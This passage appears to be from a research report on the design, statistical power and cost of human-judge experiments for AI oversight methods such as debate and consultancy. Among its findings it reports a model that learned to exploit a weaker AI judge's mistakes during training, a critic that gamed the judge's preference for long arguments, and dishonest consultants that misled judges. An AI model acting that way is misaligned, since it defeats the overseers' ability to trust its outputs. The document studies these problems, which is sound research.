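The results from Michael and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much debate's lead depends on assigning consultants a side. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants argued for each side, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants instead chose their own answers and were right 75% of the time, the same judges' accuracy would be 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 60%, or 81%, and debate's lead would shrink from 10 points to 3. The lead would disappear if consultants were right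 86% of the time.

Judges would probably trust the consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would change these figures. But the direction is clear enough, and it doesn't depend on sample size. Running a thousand more ordinary consultancies would have given a very precise estimate of the 10-point gap, but it would not have shown whether debate is better than simply asking a good model.

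Recchia and colleagues made the harder comparison in both of their studies, and neither form of help they tested raised overall accuracy. In the first, participants improved from 55% to 71% after questioning an AI model, but remained below the model's own 75%. Each participant had one question on which the model's first answer was wrong, and participants got 72 of these 192 questions right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. But for overall accuracy to be 71%, participants must also have rejected the model's answer around 100 times when it was right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

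Participants who first read AI-written arguments for both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). This is encouraging because oversight is meant to catch errors, and Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis of 96 judgments per group, so it needs a study designed to test it.

The second study was larger and had a different weakness. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the 48 questions, so all the study's evidence on how people handle wrong answers comes from about 12 questions. Participants became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them online. This effect is well established for those 12 questions because 106 people took part, but another 12 might have been easier to research.

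This study also shows how a smaller one could have misled its readers. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received AI-written research guidance scored lower than those who didn't, 72% against 74% (p = 0.027). In the second wave of 39, those with guidance scored 75% against 74%, and over both waves the difference was not significant. Recchia and colleagues had changed the instructions and added bonuses for correct answers between the waves, which may have removed a real harm. But the gap between the groups changed by only about 3 points, with an uncertainty of about 4 points either way, so chance could also explain the change.

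A small additional group did the same research without AI and averaged 73%, as good as the people who saw the AI's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study. This suggests that seeing the AI's answer first might hold back the best researchers. But the group had only ten people, they were not randomly assigned, and the interval for their average runs from 64% to 82%. The result is worth testing in a larger study, but it is too weak to justify taking the AI away.

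Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published study in which human judges did better with an oversight procedure than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. None seems to have appeared since, though one could easily have been missed. Carro and colleagues used a strong model, but they measured their 16-point gain against the judges' own first guesses, so their result doesn't show whether the judges would have done better by asking the model for its answer.

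Part of the difficulty is that a fair test is expensive. If debate's true lead over open consultancy were 3 points, as in the example with 81% and 84%, a study would need about 2,500 independent judgments under each procedure to have 80% power to detect it. Michael and colleagues collected 413 judgments across all four of their conditions.

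## How does the budget limit the difficulty of the tasks?

Researchers can work out how many judgments they can afford by dividing their budget by the cost of each judgment, which is the hourly rate times the hours it takes. With $20,000, they could buy about 3,400 ten-minute judgments at $35 an hour, or 133 one-hour judgments from specialists at $150 an hour. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time without a new procedure, and half the judgments are made with the procedure and half without it. The study with ten-minute tasks then has 80% power to detect a gain of about 4 percentage points, while the study with one-hour tasks has the same power only if the gain is about 17 points.

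| Time per judgment | Hourly rate | Judgments for $20,000 | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | $20 | 12,000 | 2 points |
| 10 minutes | $35 | 3,429 | 4 points |
| 20 minutes | $150 | 400 | 11 points |
| 1 hour | $150 | 133 | 17 points |
| 4 hours | $150 | 33 | None |

At a fixed hourly rate, making a task four times as long roughly doubles the smallest gain the study can detect. Researchers would need about $514,000 to detect a gain of 4 points with one-hour tasks. With four-hour tasks, the study would fall short of 80% power even if the procedure led judges to decide every task correctly. These estimates include only pay for judging and treat every judgment as independent.

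A small study of long tasks can still be useful if the effect is large. When Bowman and colleagues gave people an AI assistant, accuracy rose by 28 points on story questions and 18 points on exam questions. A study with 133 judgments would have about a 94% chance of detecting the larger gain and a 62% chance of detecting the smaller one. But it would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the 10-point difference that Michael and colleagues found between debate and consultancy. With one-hour tasks, $20,000 may be enough to show that help improves accuracy, but probably not to show which kind of help works best.

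### Three ways to make a task cheaper

Using questions with an existing answer key saves the cost of experts, but it also changes the experiment. In the full version of sandwiching, non-experts keep working on a model until they are convinced it is reliable. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision, so an attempt may produce only one verdict on the method. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts, so each answer became a data point.

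Bowman and colleagues argue that success with a fixed model is nearly as strong evidence as success with the full design, although some promising methods need retraining. Without the experts, researchers can use an answer key to check whether participants improved, but not to measure how much better the model could have performed with expert supervision. Using a key also limited the study to unambiguous multiple-choice questions, which are common on the web, so the model had probably been trained on similar ones. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most on tasks that differ more from a model's training.

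They also used the key to show participants the correct answer after each question. This helped participants learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, but real overseers would have to decide without such feedback whether their method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues suggest letting participants practise on a different task instead.

Flaws in an answer key also limit how much improvement a study can find. Michael and colleagues estimated that flaws in theirs capped accuracy at about 92.5%. Their judges had already reached 84% with debate, so a better procedure could raise accuracy by at most about 8.5 points. A study would need about 220 independent judgments per procedure to detect even that gain.

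Hiding a text from the judge is a cheap way to create a gap in knowledge. It also has an advantage over choosing a subject the judge doesn't know, because nobody can guess the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. Almost all the judges' accuracy above chance must therefore have come from what they learned during the session.

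The judge could close this gap by reading the story. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on questions about texts, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the text itself. But a layperson given medical journals still wouldn't have a doctor's expertise. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to differences in reasoning and persuasion. Their judges also didn't have to overcome strong opinions, which people often hold about politics or their own health.

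Carro and colleagues found a cheap way to test a real gap in knowledge. They asked members of the public about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge had to read at most 600 words of debate. Unlike a hidden story, this design tests whether people can change their minds. But the questions were hard only because the facts were unfamiliar. They didn't require long reasoning, and no expert verified the answers.

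A time limit can make an ordinary task difficult. Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit on story questions reduced the cost and gave participants a reason to use the assistant, but it may also have stopped them from checking its answers. Participants restarted the conversation an average of only 0.1 times per story question, compared with 2.0 times per exam question, where they had no time limit and often restarted to see whether the assistant would contradict itself.

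Even mild pressure can matter. Michael and colleagues set no time limit, but they lowered the judge's score slightly for every extra round. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their new reasoning. Some time pressure is realistic, since overseers may have large amounts of AI work to review. But a study with a five-minute limit can't show what happens when a person can't follow an argument however long they have.

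### Replacing the judges with AI models

Using AI judges saves far more money than any of these changes. Assuming a price of $10 per million tokens, an AI model can read a 900-word transcript for about one cent, while paying a person to read it costs about $5. At the AI price, researchers could collect more than a million verdicts for $20,000.

Kenton and colleagues took advantage of this in a 2024 study that used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images, and made about five million calls to AI models. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as the debaters and consultant, and four models of different abilities acted as judges. With one human judgment per question for each method, comparing debate with consultancy once would have taken 2,304 judgments, or about $11,500 at $5 each. Each change to the procedure would have cost thousands of dollars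 more.

Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat a more demanding baseline, in which the judge answered without help. When the researchers hid a text from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest judge. On questions without a hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037), made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters.

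Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates where one side chose its own answer and the other opposed it, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject correct ones. These results suggest measuring accuracy separately on correct and incorrect AI answers in a human study.

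*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another critiqued it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The scoring gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points compared with open consultancy for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

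Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. One of the judges that didn't benefit often stopped checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, this judge had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Human judges might also check less when someone else seems to have done the work, though we can't learn how often from an experiment with AI judges.

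AI judges also make it possible to study training, which takes too many verdicts for people to provide. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge, which gave eight verdicts on each answer. At $5 per verdict, eight human verdicts on each of only 10,000 answers would cost $400,000.

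When the model trained without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Early versions of the debate failed because the judge favoured long arguments, and the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

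### What AI judges can tell us about people

Experiments by Carro and colleagues show that an AI judge can be a misleading substitute for a person. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%. On the same questions, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop wasn't significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A researcher who tested only one of these AI judges could have concluded that debate was helpful, useless or harmful, depending on the model.

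The questions were difficult for people because they concerned obscure facts, but the AI models had probably seen many of those facts in training. The models therefore had less to learn from a debate, and they started with more correct answers that a debate could lead them to change. This difference in prior knowledge also makes it hard to say whether people were better at using the arguments.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing some AI judges to hold false beliefs. With these instructions, Sonnet 4's accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% after. But the instructions also told the judge to change its mind if it saw strong enough reasons, so the result may reflect how Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions, which a person with a false belief wouldn't have been given.

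Similar average scores don't solve the problem, because two judges can both score 70% while making different mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after debates, and two AI models scored 69.8% and 70.7%. When the researchers gave AI judges human-like personas, accuracy rose to 77% or 78%. Changing an AI judge's instructions can therefore shift its score by almost as much as the difference between debate and consultancy.

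A large number of AI verdicts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 75,000 verdicts that Carro and colleagues analysed came from only eight models, and a thousand verdicts from one model are more like a thousand from one person than one each from a thousand people. With only 128 questions and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, however often the same judge answers them.

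AI judges are useful for testing whether a procedure can work at all, comparing many versions of it and finding ways to exploit it. If developers plan to use an AI judge in training, testing that judge is also the right experiment. But results from AI judges may not apply to people. A procedure might do poorly because the judges were trained more to answer questions than to judge debates, which Kenton and colleagues suspect was true of theirs. It might also do well with AI judges but rely on arguments that humans can't follow. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) warns that AI judges are especially doubtful substitutes for people on subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs matter.

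### Short tasks or realistic ones?

The best argument for starting with cheap tasks is that many details of an oversight procedure make little difference. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the order in which debaters spoke, the number of examples the judge saw and several other settings, and few of these changes had much effect. Testing five such changes on people, with 80% power to detect a 10-point gain from each, would cost about $12,500 at $5 per judgment, or $375,000 at $150.

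Clear scoring also helps researchers learn from mistakes. Because Michael and colleagues had an answer key, they could look for the reason behind every wrong verdict. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These errors need different solutions, and researchers couldn't have separated them without knowing which answer was right.

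The argument for expensive tasks is that the work most in need of oversight may have no answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that human judgment of such work is often systematically flawed. For example, an AI system might produce ten papers that all suggest its successor is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would, but a reviewer may not notice the shared theory.

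A debater can refute a lie about a story by quoting one line, but no single quotation can show how much ten related papers should change someone's mind. Existing procedures usually break a difficult question into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each of those correctly. This assumption may hold for a short story but fail for a research programme, and we couldn't find out by collecting 10,000 more judgments on short stories.

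*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes two more realistic kinds of test. Researchers could use tasks that experts can evaluate but non-experts can't, which is close to the original idea of sandwiching. They could also use finished research projects whose results appeared too recently for the AI model to have learned them. The experiment wouldn't have to pay for the research that produced those results, but judges would still need hours to understand the evidence.

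If researchers split $20,000 evenly between ten-minute and one-hour tasks, they could detect a gain of about 6 points on the short tasks, but would need a gain of more than 20 points on the long ones. Bowman and colleagues recommend starting with simplified experiments and making them more realistic once it becomes clearer which methods are promising. For a team with this budget, that probably means spending it all on short tasks, unless it expects a very large effect on the long ones. But if every team does this, nobody will find out whether the results apply to harder tasks.

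### When better models make the questions obsolete

Expensive questions can become useless before researchers have used them enough to justify their cost. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as one of their hardest tests. *Vals AI's GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark.

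Suppose researchers want 50 wrong AI answers to see whether people can catch them. If the model is right 75% of the time, they need about 200 questions. If it is right 95% of the time, they need about 1,000. At $150 to write and check each question, the cost rises from $30,000 to $150,000. Researchers could save on judging by showing judges only some of the answers, but they would still have to pay for all the questions.

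The remaining errors also become harder to interpret. When a model disagrees with the answer key on 5% of questions, some of the mistakes may be in the key. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that researchers rarely have reliable estimates of how noisy a test is or of the highest possible score. Experts may therefore have to recheck the questions that a study of AI errors depends on.

Old questions are still useful for some experiments. If researchers assign debaters to opposing answers, one will argue for a wrong answer even if the model can answer the question correctly. A layperson who couldn't answer a GPQA question in 2024 probably still can't. But an AI judge may now be able to answer it without reading the debate, and a person who trusts the best model will be right about 95% of the time.

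Researchers could use an older model or weaken a new one, but the results might then apply less to current systems. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues discuss another team whose model had largely mastered its mathematics questions before training. They think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues instead chose harder questions, so that their model still had something to learn.

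Longer tasks don't always prevent this. METR (2026) reported in January that its collection contained 31 software tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured how long people took on only five of them. At $150 an hour, having one person attempt each of the other 26 would cost at least $31,200. The collection already had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. By May, *Epoch AI's RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reported that AI seemed able to do some software tasks that might take people weeks.

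In the earlier example, using a $15,000 expert answer key in five studies instead of one cut its cost from $50 per judgment to $10. If better models make the questions too easy after two studies, the cost falls only to $25. Researchers who pay for an expensive answer key should therefore have follow-up studies ready to run.

Epoch AI suggests replacing old tests with questions that involve images, take longer, lack simple scoring or go beyond what human experts can do. Not all of these suit an oversight experiment. For example, Epoch AI found that the best models could match only about 40% of the parts of an IKEA product to the right assembly step. This task tests AI well, but a person can probably do it without help, so it doesn't test whether someone can supervise a more capable system.

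Unsolved mathematics problems are more promising when a computer can check the solution. Researchers could ask people to judge a proposed solution with AI help, then score those judgments against the computer's check. No expert would need to know the answer in advance, and better models would produce more solutions to judge. But these problems have clear answers, so they wouldn't show whether people can judge a body of research when experts disagree about what it means.

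## How much is saved by comparing conditions on the same judges or questions?

Testing two procedures on the same questions can cut the number of judgments by about a fifth. When each judge answers many questions, having the same judges work under both procedures can halve the number. Sharing judges is riskier than sharing questions, because judges learn, tire and pick up habits.

Suppose a strong judge is right 85% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy, and a weak judge is right 70% and 60% of the time. Debate raises both judges' accuracy by 10 points. If the strong judge works only with debate and the weak one only with consultancy, debate looks 25 points better. If they swap, it looks 5 points worse. If each judge works with both procedures, debate looks 10 points better for each, because the judge's skill affects both scores equally. Using the same questions for both procedures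 cancels out question difficulty in the same way.

The variance of the estimated difference is:

variance = 2σ²(1 − r) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, σ² is the variance of a single score, and r is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. A pair can be two judgments of the same question, one under each procedure, or one judge's average scores under the two procedures. Pairing saves nothing if r is 0, and halves the number of pairs needed for the same precision if r is 0.5.

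Comparing conditions on the same judges cancels differences in how well the judges do on average, but not differences in how much a condition changes each judge's results. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) draw this distinction in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. If debate helps some judges by 20 points and others not at all, the estimate still depends on which judges the researchers hired. It depends on the choice of questions in the same way.

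The saving can be large. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed a survey in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The estimated difference between the two ratings had a standard error of 0.070 on a three-point scale when they used only each person's first answer, and 0.033 when they used both. A survey with one answer per person would have needed about 2,040 people to reach that precision. The published variances imply that the correlation between a person's two answers, r, was about 0.54. Opinions about welfare are probably more stable than right-or-wrong verdicts on different questions, however, and a similar measure had a median of 0.27 across 30 outcomes from published experiments.

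### Pairs of right and wrong verdicts

Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with an old procedure and 85% with a new one. Each question goes to two judges, one under each procedure. On 18% of questions, the verdict is wrong with the old procedure and right with the new one, and on 8% it is the other way round. On the remaining 74%, the two verdicts are both right or both wrong, so they don't favour either procedure. For 80% power, the study needs:

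pairs = [1.960√s + 0.842√(s − d²)]² / d²

In the formula, s is the share of pairs in which the verdicts differ (0.26) and d is the net gain (0.10). This gives 202 pairs, or 404 judgments, compared with about 500 without pairing. Pairing saves about 20%, or nearly $5,000 at $50 per judgment. The saving is no larger because r is only 0.21.

The researchers would expect about 36 questions to go from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. If the procedures were equally good, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

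The same 10-point gain can require very different numbers of judgments, depending on how often the verdicts differ:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | r | Pairs | Judgments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0% | 0.73 | 77 | 154 |
| 13% | 3% | 0.53 | 124 | 248 |
| 18% | 8% | 0.21 | 202 | 404 |
| 21% | 11% | 0 | 253 | 506 |

In the first row, the procedure corrects mistakes and causes none. This is unlikely when different judges make the two judgments, since some verdicts will differ only because the judges differ.

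Results from Michael and colleagues suggest that r can be close to zero. Among consultancies, the variance of verdicts was 0.21 on the same question and 0.20 overall. Among debates, it was 0.15 and 0.13. If some questions had been much harder than others, verdicts on the same question would have varied less than verdicts overall. The researchers applied the same difficulty filters to every question, which may have removed most of the differences in difficulty. They also held only about 1.5 sessions per question, so these estimates are rough. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, questions varied far more than participants did, so pairing by question would have been more useful there.

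Sharing questions between conditions is worthwhile even when r is low, because the study needs fewer questions. An unpaired study with a new question for every judgment would need 500 questions, while the paired study needs 202. At $150 to write and check each question, that saves about $45,000, far more than the saving on judges. Judd and colleagues point out that sharing questions doesn't cause order or carry-over effects, which arise only when the same people work under both conditions.

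### Sharing judges without repeating questions

Using the same judges in both conditions saves the most when each judge answers many questions. In the earlier example with 20 questions per judge and ρ = 0.05, detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% took about 2,130 judgments per condition. If each judge instead answers ten questions in each condition, the design effect falls from 1.95 to 1 − ρ, or 0.95, and the study needs about 1,040 judgments per condition. At $5 per judgment, the total cost falls from $21,300 to $10,400.

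With only four questions per judge, the design effect would fall from 1.15 to 0.95, a saving of 17%. Recchia and colleagues gave each participant in their first study four questions, all in a single condition. They gave up little by not comparing conditions on the same people, and they avoided the risk that people who had read arguments for both answers would then imagine the opposing case on later questions.

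These savings hold only if the new procedure helps every judge equally. But Michael and colleagues estimated, using a statistical model, that the gap between human debate and human consultancy varied from judge to judge with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. With AI consultants, the variation was about three times as large on the model's scale. Both estimates come from only 19 judges. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points across judges, the study in the example above needs about 1,350 judgments per condition instead of 1,040.

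The main obstacle is that nobody can judge the same question afresh twice. A judge who has followed the debate about Pashkov already knows about the planted invoice, and would remember it when questioning a consultant. A counterbalanced design avoids this by giving each judge different questions under each procedure. Researchers divide the questions into two sets, A and B, and randomly assign each judge to one of four groups:

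| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate on set A | Consultancy on set B |
| 2 | Consultancy on set B | Debate on set A |
| 3 | Debate on set B | Consultancy on set A |
| 4 | Consultancy on set A | Debate on set B |

Every judge works under both procedures, every question appears under both, and each procedure comes first equally often. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with this design, in which each participant completed one programming task with AI and another without it.

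The analysis has to take the groups into account. If set A is 10 points easier than set B, debate looks 10 points too good in groups 1 and 2 and 10 points too bad in groups 3 and 4. These errors cancel on average, but an analysis that ignores the groups treats them as random variation between judges. With ten questions per judge under each procedure, such a study would need about 27% more judges for the same precision. *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research* (1995) warned psychologists that they were routinely losing statistical power in this way.

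### Practice, fatigue and habits

Counterbalancing cancels out practice and fatigue if they affect both orders equally. For example, if everyone improves by 4 points in the second half, both procedures benefit equally. Counterbalancing doesn't cancel out a habit that judges carry over from one procedure to the other but not the other way around.

Suppose debate is truly 10 points better, and judges who start with debate learn to demand evidence, which makes them 4 points more accurate in their later consultancies. Judges who start with consultancy learn nothing that helps with debate. The measured difference is then 10 points in the first half and 6 in the second, which averages to 8. Liu and Zhang show that, in general, the bias is half the difference between the two carry-over effects, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

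Liu and Zhang advise against testing for carry-over first and combining the two halves only if the test finds none, because that test usually has less power than the test of the procedure itself. In the welfare survey, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power was 0.20 points for the wording and 0.34 for carry-over. Choosing the analysis this way also makes the confidence intervals misleading. In calculations based on that survey, 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time when there was no carry-over difference, but only 43% of the time when the difference was 0.19 points.

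Liu and Zhang recommend calculating how large the carry-over difference would have to be to make a significant result nonsignificant. It is 2(1 − 1.96/t) times the estimated benefit, where t is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. For a 10-point benefit with t = 2.8, it is 6 points, and readers can then decide whether a difference that large is plausible. In the eight papers Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated carry-over difference averaged 35% of the benefit, while the difference needed to make the result nonsignificant averaged 117%.

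Carry-over can still cancel much of the saving. Liu and Zhang cite a meta-analysis by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler that found effects were about 20% smaller in designs that measured people repeatedly. If a 5-point benefit shrinks to 4, the number of judgments needed per condition rises from 1,040 to about 1,620. If the benefit also varies between judges by 10 points, the number rises to about 2,110, almost as many as with separate groups of judges. The meta-analysis covered survey experiments, and we don't know whether the effects of oversight procedures shrink by as much, but someone planning a study should not count on the full saving.

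Researchers can leave time between sessions for habits to fade, but some people won't come back. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports a study with a 28-day break between sessions with and without AI. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 17 missed the second session, leaving 51 in the analysis. If every session paid the same, the researchers would have paid for 119 sessions and used 102, which adds 17% to the cost of each usable session. Ten of the 17 had started with AI and would have worked without it next, while seven had started without it, but chance could easily explain that difference.

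*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), which covers experiments that alternate between conditions over time, points out that longer blocks provide more usable observations per block but fewer random assignments. For a judge with 20 questions, two blocks of ten seem reasonable. Researchers could treat the first question or two after the switch as practice. If judges switched after every question, habits from one procedure could affect every later judgment.

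### When one condition always comes first

Because the unassisted questions came last, any learning would have raised the unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful, as Bowman and colleagues argue. Fatigue or a habit of relying on the assistant would have had the opposite effect. Accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. With about 400 judgments in each half, the margin of error on that change is around 6 points, and it doesn't measure what happened once the participants lost the assistant.

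Using different questions with and without the assistant added another source of error. If all four participants on a task had always given the same verdict, luck in the choice of questions could have shifted the difference by about 13 points either way. The observed gains of 18 and 28 points are larger than that, so the assistant probably did help. Still, the experiment could have balanced both the questions and the order at no extra cost. Two participants would have used the assistant on the first set of questions and the other two on the second, with one person in each pair starting without it.

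Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy late, and the resulting bias is harder to predict. Judges had more practice with debate, but any general improvement in judging would have favoured consultancy. Comparing the consultancies only with debates from the same months would remove much of this problem but leave fewer debates to analyse. A team that adds a condition partway through a study should keep running the old one and randomly assign new sessions to one or the other.

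In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the same judges worked with and without arguments in each round, so practice between rounds couldn't favour either condition. The comparison between rounds has no such protection, because all the judges moved from a weaker incentive to abstain to a stronger one. After the counterarguments, abstentions rose from 7% to 22% with arguments and from 8% to 20% without them. The stronger incentive is the likely reason, but the judges had also received feedback and reassurance that frequent abstention wouldn't disqualify them, and the experiment can't separate these influences.

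### Randomising tasks or people

Researchers can randomly assign a condition to each task, so that everyone works under both conditions, or to each person. METR randomized by task in its productivity experiments. It is now considering assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout, but warns that this would have lower statistical power.

METR's second experiment had about 800 tasks from 57 developers, or about 14 each. If the correlation between one developer's results were 0.2, randomising by developer would make the 800 tasks roughly as informative as 220 independent ones, while randomising by task would make them roughly as informative as 1,000, provided AI helped every developer equally. The 0.2 is an assumption, but working speed probably varies more from person to person than accuracy on multiple-choice questions does.

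Randomising by developer would give people less reason to hold back tasks, but METR expects it to worsen the selection bias in who takes part. In most oversight experiments, the researchers choose the questions, so judges can't withhold those they would dislike answering without help. Randomising by task therefore suits these studies better than it suits METR's. Judges can still rush or quit, so researchers should check whether they do so more often under one procedure.

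Randomising by person makes sense when a procedure permanently changes how people work. For example, someone who has taken a course on spotting misleading arguments can't go back to judging questions as if they hadn't. It is also better when judges who see both procedures would guess which one the researchers favour and try harder with it.

### Measuring skill beforehand

When judges can't switch procedures, researchers can test their skill first and adjust for it in the analysis. If the correlation between the test and the main scores is r, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the required sample by 25%, and one of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%. Subtracting each judge's test score from their main score works less well, and if the two scores vary equally, it increases the variance unless r is above 0.5.

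In the example with 20 questions per judge and ρ = 0.05, scores on a ten-question test would have a correlation of about 0.42 with the main scores if both measured the same skill. Using the test would reduce the number of judges needed by 18%. But if its questions cost as much as the main ones, each judge would cost 50% more, and the whole study would cost 23% more. A test is worth adding only if its questions are much cheaper than the main ones or the researchers need it anyway.

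Khan and colleagues had candidates answer 24 questions to select the best judges. A test of that length could reduce the number of judgments needed by about 29% at no extra cost, though the saving would be smaller if the selected judges were more alike in skill. The table compares the options for detecting an improvement from 75% to 80%, assuming each judge makes 20 judgments at $5 each and leaving out the cost of the tests.

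| Design | Judgments per condition | Judging cost, both conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate judges | 2,130 | $21,300 |
| Separate judges, adjusted for a 10-question test | 1,750 | $17,500 |
| Separate judges, adjusted for a 24-question test | 1,520 | $15,200 |
| Same judges, equal benefit for everyone | 1,040 | $10,400 |
| Same judges, benefit varies by 10 points | 1,350 | $13,500 |
| Same judges, benefit varies and carry-over shrinks it by 20% | 2,110 | $21,100 |

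Adjusting for scores on a 24-question test saves a little over half as much as using the same judges across conditions would at best, without the risk that judging under one procedure affects later judgments under another.

A judge's first guess on each question can also serve as a baseline. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recorded the probabilities participants assigned to each answer before and after they questioned the AI model. Researchers can use the first probability to adjust for what a participant already knew about the question. This works only if judges know something to begin with, and the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

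Asking judges for a first guess may also change how well they do afterwards. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with AI did worse when they saw its answer before they could try the problem themselves. If judges under both procedures guess first, the comparison is still fair, but the results may not apply to overseers who see the AI's answer straight away.

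## When does it pay to redirect or stop spending during a study?

The calculations so far assume that researchers fix the number of judgments before the study starts. Researchers can also check the results partway through, then stop or decide where to spend the remaining money. Stopping early is the most dependable way to save. If a procedure works, a study with two planned checks of the results before the end needs 20% to 28% fewer judgments on average. Spending more on the questions where verdicts vary most usually saves less. Shifting judges towards whichever procedure is ahead is a good way to choose among many versions, but it can spoil a comparison between two.

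None of the oversight experiments discussed here appears to have used any of these kinds of formal rule, though others may have. The evidence on such rules comes from medical statistics, translation contests and tests of AI models.

### Stopping early

Testing the data repeatedly as they come in makes a false positive more likely. If two procedures are equally good, a single test at the 5% level finds a difference 5% of the time. Lakens (2014), in *data peeking without p hacking*, shows that testing three times and stopping at the first significant result raises this to 10.7%. With ten looks, it is 19%, according to *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated researchers who test after every new observation. By the time they had 25 observations per group, more than a quarter had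 found a difference that didn't exist. In one survey Albers cites, 56% of American psychologists admitted to having collected data this way at least once.

Group sequential designs keep the chance of a false positive over the whole study at 5% by setting a stricter threshold at each look. The Pocock rule uses the same threshold every time, about 0.029 for two looks and 0.022 for three. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very strict threshold and ends close to the usual 0.05.

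Suppose researchers want 90% power to detect an improvement from 75% to 85%. With a single test at the end, they need 331 independent judgments per condition, or 662 in total. The next table applies the ratios in *Chapter 11* to this study, with three equally spaced analyses, including the final one. Both rules in the table stop the study early only if the new procedure is ahead.

| Rule | p-value needed at each look | Maximum judgments | Average if the gain is real | Average if there is no gain |
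|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One test at the end | 0.05 | 662 | 662 | 662 |
| Pocock | 0.022, 0.022, 0.022 | 762 | 477 | 754 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005, 0.014, 0.045 | 673 | 529 | 671 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the researchers first look after about 224 judgments and stop only if the new procedure leads by about 19 points. After 448 judgments, a lead of 9 points is enough. If they reach 673 judgments, they need a lead of 6 points. When the true gain is 10 points, they have a 6% chance of stopping at the first look and a 53% chance at the second. At $50 per judgment, the average cost falls from $33,100 to $26,400.

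The Pocock rule saves more judgments when the procedure works, but needs 14% more than a single test when it doesn't. If half the procedures that researchers test give the full 10-point gain and the others give none, the O'Brien–Fleming rule needs slightly fewer judgments on average (600 compared with 616).

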